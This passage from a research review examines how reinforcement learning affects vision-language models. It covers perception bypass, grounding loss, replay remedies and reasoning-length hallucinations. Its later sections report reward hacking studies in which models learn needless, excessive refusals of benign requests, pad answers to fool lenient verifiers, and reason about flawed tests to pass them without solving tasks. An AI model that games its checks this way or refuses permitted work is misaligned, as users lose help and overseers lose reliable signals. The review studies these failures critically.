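The declines follow no clear pattern across models. The largest was 3 points on RealWorldQA. That isn't far outside ordinary variation, since changing only how the judge model scored answers moved the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the same benchmark from 68.6 to 70.5.

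These results show that a model can learn to draw boxes without a general decline, but not that the box reward is harmless by itself. The training also included 14,000 questions without boxes, which the researchers added to help with charts and academic subjects, and it began with SFT on 35,000 examples.

A smaller experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model comes closer to isolating the effect of the boxes. Every version started from the same SFT model, and the researchers tested each one reasoning in words alone.

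| Reinforcement learning after SFT | Average of five benchmarks | MMStar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.1 | 65.0 |
| Reasoning in words only | 69.1 | 64.9 |
| Reasoning with boxes only | 71.1 | 66.2 |
| Both, without the judge's score | 71.0 | 64.7 |
| Full method | 72.4 | 66.3 |

Training with boxes beat training with words alone on all five benchmarks. Three of these test small details in images, where finding the right spot helps. MMStar is broader, and its differences are small enough that they could be noise. The version with boxes was also rewarded for correct answers, which may have protected its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version on box overlap without an answer reward.

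Zhang and colleagues did find one drawback, but it came from writing boxes during the test. They took two existing models that had learned to reason with crops or boxes, DeepEyes and TreeVGR, and told them to reason in words instead. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 74.1% to 75.1% for DeepEyes and from 74.7% to 75.7% for TreeVGR, compared with 70.1% for the Qwen model that both started from. Cropping the image helped DeepEyes when the box was accurate and hurt when it wasn't, while TreeVGR did better with words alone however accurate its boxes were. They think that producing coordinates interferes with answering the question, even when learning to produce them has made the model better at answering.

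## Can rewarding correct answers weaken what a model sees?

Many developers reward a vision-language model only for matching the reference answer to a question about a picture. Perception, the ability to find and read what is in the image, then affects the reward only when the model needs it to answer. Suppose a geometry question states two angles of a triangle in words and asks for the third. A model that subtracts the two angles from 180 degrees earns full reward without using the drawing. Wang and colleagues call this perception bypass.

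A reply can earn full reward even when its written reasoning contradicts its answer. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) found in *Prioritizing the Best* that rewarding only the answer makes such contradictions more common. When they also ranked the correct replies to each question by the quality of their reasoning, a measure of accuracy that takes reliability into account rose from 47.4% to 54.7%.

### Learning geometry from grey rectangles

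In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the benefit of answer training comes from the images. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,288 geometry questions for 100 steps of GRPO. Some runs used the real diagrams, while others replaced each one with a caption the same model had written without seeing the question, with a plain grey rectangle, or with nothing. They then tested every model on 601 new questions with the real diagrams. The table gives averages over three runs.

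| Shown with each training question | Accuracy with real diagrams | Share of the real-image gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Before training) | 17.5% | |
| Real diagram | 41.3% | 100% |
| Caption | 34.6% | 72% |
| Nothing | 31.2% | 57% |
| Grey rectangle | 30.0% | 52% |

The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 23.5% to 48.3% when trained on real diagrams, and to 42.8% when trained on grey rectangles. Training on grey rectangles therefore produced 78% of the gain from real diagrams. The 78% estimate comes from one run of each kind, and its 95% interval is 64% to 92%.

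A model can earn reward with a grey rectangle in place of the diagram because some questions give enough information in words, and because it sometimes guesses right. Before training, the small model answered 9% of the test questions correctly this way. If one answer in a GRPO group of five is correct, that answer gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5, so even rare successes have a strong effect on training.

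Part of the gain could come from learning to state an answer in a form the scoring program can read. The untrained model failed to do this on 104 of the 601 questions. But on the other 497, grey training still recovered 51% of the real-image gain, so readable answers don't explain all of it. The model probably also got better at working through problems, and could apply this to diagrams it first saw in the test.

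Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, had already found much the same on four visual mathematics benchmarks. Training with blank images gave their 3-billion-parameter model about half the usual gain. At 7 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 50.9% to 53.5% with real images, 53.2% with blank ones and 54.2% with images from unrelated questions. These differences are too small to show that unrelated images work better than the correct ones, but the correct images clearly weren't adding much.

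The same study also tested the models on MathVerse, a benchmark that varies how much of a problem's information is written out. Normal training raised the larger model's accuracy by 5 points when the text contained most of the information, and by between 1 and 2 points when the diagram contained more of it.

One result from Zhang and colleagues conflicts with their conclusion that this kind of training makes models rely more on text. Blanking the test images lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 21.7 points before normal training and by 22.8 points after it. The trained model used images as much as before, though it hadn't learned much from them.

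### Better at geometry, worse at finding points

Ye and colleagues tested whether models had lost the ability to use images, rather than just failed to learn from them. They made plots of labelled points and asked for coordinates, counting a success only if the model was right on two versions of a plot with different answers. In some plots an arrow marked the point, so the model only had to read off a value. In others the question just named a point, such as K8, and the model had to find it.

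After 100 steps of geometry training, the small model was about 14 percentage points better at reading marked points, whether it had trained on real diagrams or grey rectangles. It barely improved at finding named points when trained on real diagrams (+1.8 percentage points) and got slightly worse when trained on grey rectangles (−2.8).

The researchers then trained two models for 400 steps, with real diagrams throughout.

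| Step | Geometry, run 1 | Geometry, run 2 | Named points, run 1 | Named points, run 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

By the end of training, both models were far better at geometry than the base model but 4 to 5 points worse at finding named points. Ye and colleagues call this *grounding corrosion*. The loss is modest, but its 95% interval excludes zero for both models.

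Geometry accuracy also fell after step 200, but comparing only the start and finish hides this. A developer who kept the version with the best geometry score would have stopped at step 200, when the score on named points had dropped by less than 1 point. Most of the damage in this experiment came later, when training was no longer improving geometry accuracy.

The cause is uncertain. These two runs were longer than the earlier ones and used different questions and a different implementation of the reward. They also let training change the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers. Changes to the encoder are an obvious possible cause, but they can't be the only one, because the small loss after grey training occurred with a frozen encoder.

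The three grey-trained models made largely the same errors. Each run failed on between 45 and 51 pairs of plots that the base model had solved, and 39 of these pairs were the same in all three. All three runs were wrong on 40 individual plots, and on 39 of those they gave the same wrong answer. In 14 cases they answered 1 when the correct value was −1. Models trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes. This pattern suggests that answer training pushes the model towards particular habits, such as dropping a minus sign, rather than damaging it at random, whatever images accompany the questions.

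Answer training doesn't always weaken grounding, and it can improve it. The main evidence for this comes from the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. After 100 steps with real diagrams, its success at finding named points rose 3.5 points from 76.8%, and it rose 3.8 points on a second set of plots. Grey training produced no clear change. But the small model had also improved slightly by step 100, and Ye and colleagues didn't train the larger model for 400 steps.

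### Questions that require looking

If a model learns only what the reward requires, a natural remedy is to ask questions it can't answer without the image. Ye and colleagues add that the questions mustn't be so hard that every answer in a GRPO group is wrong.

The training questions describe a point without naming it. For one plot with eight labelled points, the question is: "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1). In a second version of the plot, K8 is at (6, −1), so the answer changes from −1 to 6. In other pairs, the second plot has a different lowest point, or differs in a way that doesn't affect the answer. A companion question requires only the label of the lowest point. With two questions per plot, the 720 pairs of plots give 2,880 training prompts.

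Before training, the researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter model with and without images. Without images, it got 133 of 46,080 answers right. With images, about 93% of the prompts produced both right and wrong answers and had a higher success rate than they did without images.

They then trained this model with ordinary GRPO, giving half the reward for a correct answer and half for the right format. On new plots with 20 points, more crowded than any in training, the model found the described point and read its coordinate correctly 42.5% of the time before this training, 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Accuracy also rose on questions it had never practised, from 62% to 95% for named points on the same crowded plots and from 76.8% to 94.8% on the older test with paired plots.

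A model trained on the same prompts with grey rectangles in place of the images gained nothing, on average over four runs. This result is of limited use because the model earned almost no reward for correct answers and so had little to learn from. A better comparison kept the images and added a caption to each prompt, from which the model could often read the answer. This model earned as much reward as the one trained without captions, with 97% to 99% of its training answers correct by step 30. But when it had to answer without captions, its success rate had risen by only 12 percentage points, compared with 32 for the other model. Both models had the same images, questions and reward, so the difference must come from the captions providing an easier way to get the answer.

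The vision encoder stayed frozen in these runs, so it produced the same numbers for each image before and after training. The improvement came entirely from how the language part of the model used those numbers. At least on these plots, the base model's poor results didn't mean that its encoder had missed the relevant details.

Training only on plots had a drawback. Ye and colleagues mixed different proportions of plots and ordinary questions about images, and trained one model for 30 steps on each mixture.

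| Share of plots in training | Described points (20-point plots) | Ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Before training) | 47.0% | 50.9% |
| None | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| One third | 74.5% | 51.9% |
| Two thirds | 74.0% | 52.2% |
| All | 80.0% | 41.9% |

When plots made up a third of the training questions, the model gained most of the new skill and kept its old accuracy, but it lost most of the improvement on ordinary questions. When it trained on plots alone, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 9 points. Nearly all of that loss was on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. The plot questions never offered options, so the model may just have become less likely to choose one.

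All of this evidence comes from simple plots. With photographs, it is much harder to guarantee that answering a question requires looking at the image, since a model can often guess, for example, that a kitchen contains a sink.

### One loss among many gains

In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for damage across a wider range of abilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 500 steps on ThinkLite-VL-70k, a set of about 70,000 questions on mathematics, charts and natural images. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for writing out its reasoning in the right format, and applied no KL penalty.

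| Benchmark | Before training | After reasoning training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LISA (finding objects from indirect descriptions) | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading and locating text) | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| MMBench (general) | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind users) | 50.8 | 62.5 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 67.6 | 75.0 |
| MMMU-Pro (many subjects) | 25.6 | 33.9 |
| MathVista | 61.7 | 65.5 |
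| MathVision | 9.5 | 24.9 |
| MathVerse | 26.3 | 40.7 |

The average of the nine scores rose from 46.4 to 52.9, while the LISA score fell by 7.6 points. Shen and colleagues saw their largest gain on LISA when they rewarded a smaller Qwen model for overlap, so the same ability can improve or decline depending on what the reward covers.

Phan and colleagues describe the drop as forgetting, which is plausible, but output format may explain part of it. None of the training answers was a set of coordinates, and scores like these can collapse when a model merely stops replying in the expected format. In the same evaluation, Vision-R1, a published reasoning model, scored exactly 0 on AI2D, where guessing among four options would score about 25. Format may also account for some of the gains, since a base model that often states its answers badly can raise its score just by stating them properly.

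The paper also compares published reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Most of the reasoning models were worse at perception and at handling degraded images. The exception was MiMo-VL, whose developers trained it with rewards for several kinds of task at once.

### Replay with shifting weights

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* proposes a remedy called RECAP, which mixes examples of older skills into the reasoning training, a technique called replay, and keeps adjusting how much each objective counts. In the main experiment, the replayed data were box-drawing examples from RefCOCO and images of text, which the model learned to read by supervised training. The five objectives were correct reasoning answers, reasoning format, IoU, box-answer format, and predicting the right text.

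1. At each step, the program draws examples from all three sources equally and computes a loss for each objective. A lower loss is better.
2. For the first 20 steps, every objective has a weight of 1.
3. After that, the program compares each objective's average loss over the last 10 steps with its average over the 10 before. Dividing the older average by the newer gives a progress score *c*, which is above 1 if the loss is falling and about 1 if it has levelled off.
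4. It also computes an instability score *i*, the spread of the loss over those 20 steps divided by the sum of the two averages.
5. It converts the sum *c* + *i* into a weight for each of the *K* objectives:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\, e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}}$$

6. The model trains on the weighted average of the losses, and the cycle repeats.

The constant *T* controls how far the weights can spread, and Phan and colleagues set it to 5. Models learn the answer format quickly, so its loss soon levels off and its weight drops, while the loss for correct reasoning keeps fluctuating and gets more weight.

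RECAP raised LISA to 67.2, above the base model, and matched or beat reasoning-only training on every other benchmark except VizWiz, where it was half a point lower. It's less clear that the shifting weights caused these gains. Late in training, an objective that has levelled off scores about 1, and reasoning accuracy, the least stable objective, scores about 1.3. With *T* at 5, reasoning accuracy then gets only about 6% more weight than an objective that has levelled off. Early in training the weights can differ more. Under the formula, an objective whose loss has just halved gets 22% more weight than one that has stalled, even though the paper describes the rule as favouring objectives that are slow to converge.

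Replay without any reweighting did most of the work:

| Training | LISA | MathVerse | OCRBench v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 65.1 | 26.3 | 39.5 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 40.7 | 38.6 |
| Replay, equal shares | 65.2 | 36.1 | 38.1 |
| Replay, shares by dataset size | 66.8 | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 40.8 | 39.7 |

RefCOCO is by far the largest of the three datasets, so when examples are sampled by dataset size, about 70% of them are box-drawing. That alone brings the LISA score within half a point of RECAP's. LISA also tests box-drawing, so the recovery partly reflects direct practice. Practice didn't always help, though. Both kinds of plain replay included examples of reading text, but both scored slightly lower on OCRBench v2 than reasoning-only training.

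RECAP's more distinctive result is that it kept the reasoning gains, while plain replay lost some of them. If this holds over repeated runs, RECAP's weighting matters more than the arithmetic suggests.

### Does longer reasoning make models see things?

Reasoning training usually teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. A common worry is that the longer it writes, the more it relies on its own text instead of the image, until it describes things that aren't in the image. Researchers call these errors *hallucinations*.

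*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen models they came from and found that all eight reasoning models hallucinated more on five perception benchmarks. In one case, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone did better than those first given supervised training on worked examples of reasoning.

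Liu and colleagues also varied how long the models reasoned by adjusting the models' internal activity. As reasoning got longer, accuracy on perception typically rose and then fell, and the best length was shorter than it was for mathematics. Leaving the reasoning empty also made results worse. The eight models had different training data and recipes, and the researchers did not retrain any of them under controlled conditions, so they call their conclusions about training observational.

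In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, accuracy peaked before the end of the reasoning and then dropped by more than 2 points. GPT-5 classified the errors of one model, Vision-R1, and attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic. In about a third of the perception errors, the model would have been right if stopped at some earlier point.

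That last figure probably overstates the harm, because the model had several chances. With four options, three independent guesses include the right one 58% of the time. A more direct test showed the model the image again at four points during its reasoning, which raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over normal reasoning. The model's attention to the image, which had faded as it wrote, also jumped each time. So fading attention seems to cause some errors, though not many. Tian and colleagues then trained a model with an extra reward for correctly judging claims about the image at points during its reasoning, and report average gains of 2 to 4 points over strong alternatives.

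Later comparisons suggest the effect depends on the task. *OVO-S-Bench* tests spatial understanding of video and includes nine models that can answer with or without written reasoning.

| Task | Source | Change with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combining several video frames | *OVO-S-Bench* | +3.9 points |
| Describing the current view | *OVO-S-Bench* | −1.0 |
| Counting visible floors | *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* | −7.4 |
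| Judging volume | *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* | −8.9 |

Six of the nine models in *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) showed the small loss on the current view. The larger losses come from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which averaged results across 12 open-weight models and limited their reasoning to 1,024 tokens by default.

Models that reason can also fail by never reaching an answer. *You Only Think Once* (2026) tested six small models on MathVision and found that this explained more of their failures when they reasoned than faulty deduction did. The models kept rechecking unclear details, such as crowded labels or a faint right-angle mark, without seeing them any better. When they did finish, they were more accurate than when they answered directly, although they may have finished mainly on the easier questions. The problem was worse when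 the question appeared only in the image, and it mostly disappeared at 4 billion parameters.

In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), researchers compared pairs of one hallucinated and one sound answer, and could tell which was which from the length of the reasoning about 78% of the time. But hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, so shortening the reasoning wouldn't necessarily reduce errors.

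Some results for stronger models are more encouraging. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.6's errors on perceptual questions from 3.7% to 1.7%, though its errors about causes and effects rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. But a model could answer those perceptual questions by reading the supplied context carefully, so they are a poor test of finding faint details in a photograph.

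Models sometimes drop the reasoning when it doesn't increase their reward. When Phan and colleagues trained a model to draw boxes and rewarded it for including a reasoning section, the section shrank from several hundred characters to a few dozen or fewer. In one example from late in training, it contained only the coordinates of the box. *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models* (2025) builds on this idea with a model that has short and long reasoning modes. That model hallucinated less than models trained to reason at length on everything.

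### Why only some abilities suffer

The simplest explanation is that training preserves the skills needed to earn the reward. Geometry questions often require reading a number off a diagram, which the models got better at, but rarely require finding a named point on a plot, where the small model stalled and then declined. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, most of the benchmarks that improved require a short written answer, like the training questions, and the clearest loss was on the one that requires a location.

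Perception and reasoning can also interfere with each other directly. *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026) separated the tokens in which a model describes the image from those in which it reasons, and found that training on only one type can harm the other skill. Training on both together gave more balanced results.

In these results, perception and reasoning do not seem to compete for a fixed capacity. Training data that was one-third plots taught a model to find points without lowering its ordinary accuracy, and RECAP improved results on both LISA and mathematics. The abilities seem to decline because they are left out of training, which is a more hopeful explanation, though whether this is ordinary forgetting is a separate question. If so, a remedy protects only the abilities it includes. Ye and colleagues' plots required careful looking, but the model trained on them alone still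 became much worse at multiple-choice questions.

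## Which rewards, model sizes and algorithms make the damage worse?

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on the same task, using Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model saw an image with a request, and had to answer helpfully if the request was benign and refuse if it was risky.

Every model went through SFT on 2,439 examples, then KL-penalised GRPO on 649 requests. The test set had 320 requests, of which 239 were benign and 81 risky.

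### Three rewards for one task

The *outcome-only* reward depends mainly on whether the reply contains a refusal:

| Request | Refusal | Any other reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The reward also deducts 0.01 per word and doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a vague six-word reply to a benign request scores higher than an accurate 100-word answer.

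This reward favours the right decision if the model can tell how risky a request is. An unsure model gets a higher average reward by refusing whenever the chance of risk is above one third, or above about 22% if an answer would be 100 words longer than a refusal. Because 36% of the training requests were risky, a model that couldn't tell them from the rest would do slightly better by refusing everything (0.12 on average, before the deduction for length) than by answering everything (−0.12).

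The *answer-aware* reward reduces the points at stake in that decision by about 60% and adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer written by a larger Qwen model. The *evidence-aware* reward also gives credit for words on a list of things visible in the image, and penalises words that are in neither the list nor the reference answer.

### What the measures count

Yao and colleagues used a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters, which they call the oracle, as their gold measure. It receives the image, the request, its risk label and the reference answer. In one test, it labels a single reply as hacked or not. In another, it scores the SFT model's reply and the trained model's reply from 0 to 10.

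| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Reward hacking rate | Share of the trained model's replies that the oracle labels hacked |
| Newly rewarded failure rate | The same share, counting only requests where the trained model's reply earns more reward than the SFT model's |
| Reward-oracle gap | Average change in the oracle's score from the SFT model to the trained model |
| Worse rate | Share of requests where the trained model's reply gets the lower oracle score |

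The reward-oracle gap contains no reward term, despite its name. "Hacked" is also a loose label, because the oracle isn't given the reward. The oracle's instructions for this label list generic or irrelevant replies, needless refusals and excessive caution. They omit helpful answers to dangerous requests, although the 0-to-10 score does penalise those.

Suppose the trained model answers 1,000 requests and the oracle labels 300 of its replies as hacked, so the reward hacking rate is 30%. On 600 of the requests, the trained model's reply earns more reward than the SFT model's, and 240 of those 600 replies are hacked. The newly rewarded failure rate is 240/600, or 40%. On the other 400 requests, 60 replies are hacked, or 15%.

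Yao and colleagues treat a newly rewarded rate above the overall rate as confirmation that training actively creates failures, and they recommend monitoring it during training. It does show that hacked replies are more common where the reward rose, which is a bad sign for the reward. But the measure doesn't check whether the SFT model's reply had already failed, so two very different training runs can produce the same numbers:

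| | Hacked before training | Hacked after | Newly rewarded failure rate | New failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training creates failures | 60 | 300 | 40% | 240 |
| Training only repairs them | 460 | 300 | 40% | 0 |

In the second run, the SFT model had already failed on all 240 requests, and training fixed 160 other replies. A reply can stay bad and still get a higher reward. For instance, cutting 30 words from a needless refusal raises the reward by 0.3.

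The measure also becomes less informative as training raises the reward. If the reward rose on every request, the two rates would be equal, however much harm training had done. A direct test would count the replies that the oracle accepted before training and rejected afterwards. Yao and colleagues don't report the SFT model's hacking rate, so readers can't work out this count from their results.

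### Created or inherited?

Evidence from text-only models is divided on whether reinforcement learning creates hacks or only makes existing ones more common. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a preregistered comparison in which a trained model's wrong programs were apparently ones the base model already wrote.

Training can make a cheat more common even if the model learns no new ones. In theory, if training with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, replies that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives an honest solution 8% of the time, a cheat that earns the same reward 2% of the time, and a worthless reply otherwise. Training that eliminates the worthless replies leaves 80% honest solutions and 20% cheats, so the cheat becomes ten times as common.

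Real training updates one set of parameters for all prompts, so learning a cheat on one prompt can make it more likely on others. In the experiments in *Wrong the Same Way*, hacking increased when the same cheat worked on more prompts, and giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. Shared parameters would also help refusals spread, because a stock refusal can be reused on almost any request, whereas a good answer fits only one.

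### Better rewards, less damage

The table shows the reward hacking rate on the 320 test requests, along with the two comparisons with the SFT model under the answer-aware reward.

| Parameters | Hacked, outcome-only | Hacked, answer-aware | Hacked, evidence-aware | Score change, answer-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
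| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Under the outcome-only reward, the average oracle score fell by 0.98 at 2 billion parameters and by 0.64 at 32 billion. The largest model's replies were worse than the SFT model's on 54.9% of requests. This last figure is better evidence of damage from training than the newly rewarded failure rate, because it is based on comparing replies from before and after training.

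Since the oracle labelled only 18.3% of the largest model's replies hacked, at least 36.6% of its replies got worse without being hacked. Many of these may simply have less content, because the outcome-only reward gives no credit for content and penalises every word. "Over-optimisation" describes such a decline better than "reward hacking".

The answer-aware reward turned the average decline into an improvement, although at 8 billion parameters the improvement was practically zero. Part of the improvement may come from how it was measured. The reward counts words shared with the reference answer, and the oracle is given the same reference when it grades replies, so a reply that imitates the reference could score well on both. Human judges who hadn't seen the reference would be a stricter test.

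The oracle's errors matter most when hacking is rare. Suppose it labels 10% of sound replies as hacked and misses 10% of hacked ones. A measured rate of 42.6% would then mean a true rate of about 41%, but a measured rate of 11.9% would mean a true rate of only about 2%. The oracle's actual error rates are unknown. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL picked the preferred answer 73.9% of the time, averaged over five benchmarks. The oracle is much bigger and has a reference answer, so it probably does better. But it belongs to the same family as the models it grades and may miss the same errors they do.

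### Does a bigger model help?

Almost all of the fall in hacking under the outcome-only reward came between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The further drop above 8 billion, from 19.1% to 18.3%, amounts to about three requests. The 2-billion-parameter model's weights were also stored at lower precision during supervised fine-tuning, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Results from text-only models are mixed. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also found more reward hacking in less capable models. Hacking increased with program length, and the worst cases on the longest tasks were extreme.

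Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found no benefit from size by a different measure. They trained models to satisfy checklists for medical questions, with GPT-4o mini judging each item. At regular checkpoints, they measured what share of the items newly credited by this judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. The share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, although the panel's scores showed that the larger models gave better answers overall.

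The survey by Wang and colleagues assumes that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found. Some evidence supports this assumption for hacks that take skill. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming tasks with tests that a program could fool, and noticed that the larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests. In their main experiment, the score on the flawed tests reached 86%, while the score on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

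These findings are compatible if larger models are better at some hacks but not others. Refusing needlessly takes no skill, and under the outcome-only reward it increases the expected reward only when the model can't assess the risk. More capable models assess risk better, so they gain less from refusing. Passing a test suite without solving the task, however, may require the abilities that come with size.

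### Ambiguous requests

In a second version of the experiment, Yao and colleagues added low- and medium-risk requests to both the training set and the test set. The reference response to these requests is an answer followed by a short safety note, but the outcome-only reward gives 2 for a refusal and 0.5 for an answer.

Hacking rates rose. At 2 billion parameters, they went from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward, from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer-aware reward, and from 27.7% to 36.7% under the evidence-aware reward. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but the answer-aware rate rose at all four model sizes.

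Yao and colleagues attribute the increase in hacking to the design of the rewards, not the difficulty of the requests. That explanation fits the outcome-only reward. But the answer-aware reward is higher for answering ambiguous requests than for refusing them, and at 2 billion parameters hacking increased almost as much with it. At least some of the increase therefore probably comes from requests that are harder for the model, or harder for the oracle to grade.

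The change of test set adds to the uncertainty. If the 2-billion-parameter model trained with the outcome-only reward kept its rate of 42.6% on the clear requests, its rate on the ambiguous ones must be about 58%. But training on ambiguous requests could also have made it refuse more of the clear ones. Testing both versions of the model on the same clear requests would show whether it did.

### Ranking the algorithms

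Yao and colleagues also compared GRPO with two related algorithms. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO, a GRPO variant, normally sets separate limits on how far a token's probability can rise and fall in one update.

The reward in this comparison was artificial and did not depend on the risk label. It gave 5 points for the exact phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a further deduction for replies over 15 words. An ordinary 100-word answer scored −9.5.

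| Algorithm | Reward hacking rate, 2 to 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 48% to 53% |
| RLOO | 67% to 68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

DAPO was about as bad as RLOO in the smallest model and slightly better than GRPO in the largest. Yao and colleagues attribute its improvement to the separate limits, but their listed settings use a single limit of 0.2, so this explanation is doubtful.

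They call GRPO the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the best policy under the artificial reward is to refuse everything, and an algorithm that learns this policy slowly looks robust. GRPO was the slowest of the three to raise the reward at 2 billion parameters, and it might be just as slow to learn from a good reward. RLOO's almost constant hacking rate could be a ceiling. The oracle doesn't count a correct refusal of a risky request as hacking, so the hacking rate of a model that refuses everything roughly equals the share of benign requests in the test.

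The scale of the reward matters too. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is the exact phrase and earns 5, while the other seven are short ordinary replies that each earn −1. RLOO gives the phrase an advantage of 5 − (−1) = 6, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives it 2.65. RLOO's advantage is more than twice as large, but the KL penalty is the same. If every reward were a tenth as large, RLOO's advantage would drop to 0.6 while GRPO's stayed at 2.65, and the algorithms' ranking could change.

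Other training choices can matter as much as the algorithm. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of text-only Qwen models on programming tasks with known loopholes. They noted when hacks first made up at least half of a model's answers. This happened earlier when they sampled more answers per prompt or ordered the prompts from easy to hard. Reordering the same tasks nearly doubled the length of training before hacks reached that share. Runs that started with a higher hacking rate didn't necessarily reach it sooner.

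Results also varied between repeated runs with identical settings. Deng and colleagues used five such runs to predict the typical takeover time in five others, and were off by about 24%. Yao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences they found between algorithms need confirmation.

### Keyword checks and learned judges

In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the evidence-aware reward led to slightly more hacking than the answer-aware one at every model size, although a reward that checks the image might be expected to protect perception. Its keyword check gives credit for naming objects in the image, whether or not they matter to the answer. It can also penalise a correct description for using a synonym that isn't on the keyword list.

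The increases were between 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points, or 7 to 11 requests out of 320. Any one of them could be due to chance, and the four results share the same test requests, so they are weaker evidence than four independent experiments. The keyword check clearly didn't help, but it is less certain that it did harm.

On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language judge, which decided whether each reply was grounded in the image. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the verifier's reliability determines whether visual evidence helps, but the task changed along with the verifier. The same 235-billion-parameter model also served as both the reward judge and the oracle, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce replies that this model scores highly.

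Mahmoud and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, though without images. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical checklists with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. The share of newly credited items that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

Even the stronger judge couldn't make up for what the checklists left out. Judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate.

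The direction of a verifier's errors can matter more than their number. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a text task in which a program could check exactly whether each reason the model cited was relevant, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several degraded versions of that check. When the check was too lenient, the model exploited it by padding its list of reasons. An imperfect language-model judge did no harm because its errors did not change the ranking of answers.

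### Judges that barely look

A judge can protect perception only if its scores depend on the image, and many judges rely mostly on the text. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models, each on one of three sets of human or AI preferences between answers about images. On new examples from the set used in training, the reward models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time, and removing the images lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. On examples from the other sets, accuracy was 68.1%.

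In one dataset, the bad answers are good answers with false details inserted, which often added descriptions that nobody had asked for. A reward model could therefore learn to reject answers with irrelevant description without checking them against the picture. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues trained a second reward model without images and split the unfamiliar examples by whether it chose correctly. On average, the ordinary reward model was 39.5 points less accurate on the examples the text-only model got wrong than on the rest.

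Giving more weight during training to examples that the text-only model gets wrong raised accuracy on unfamiliar sets from 68.1% to 78.5%.

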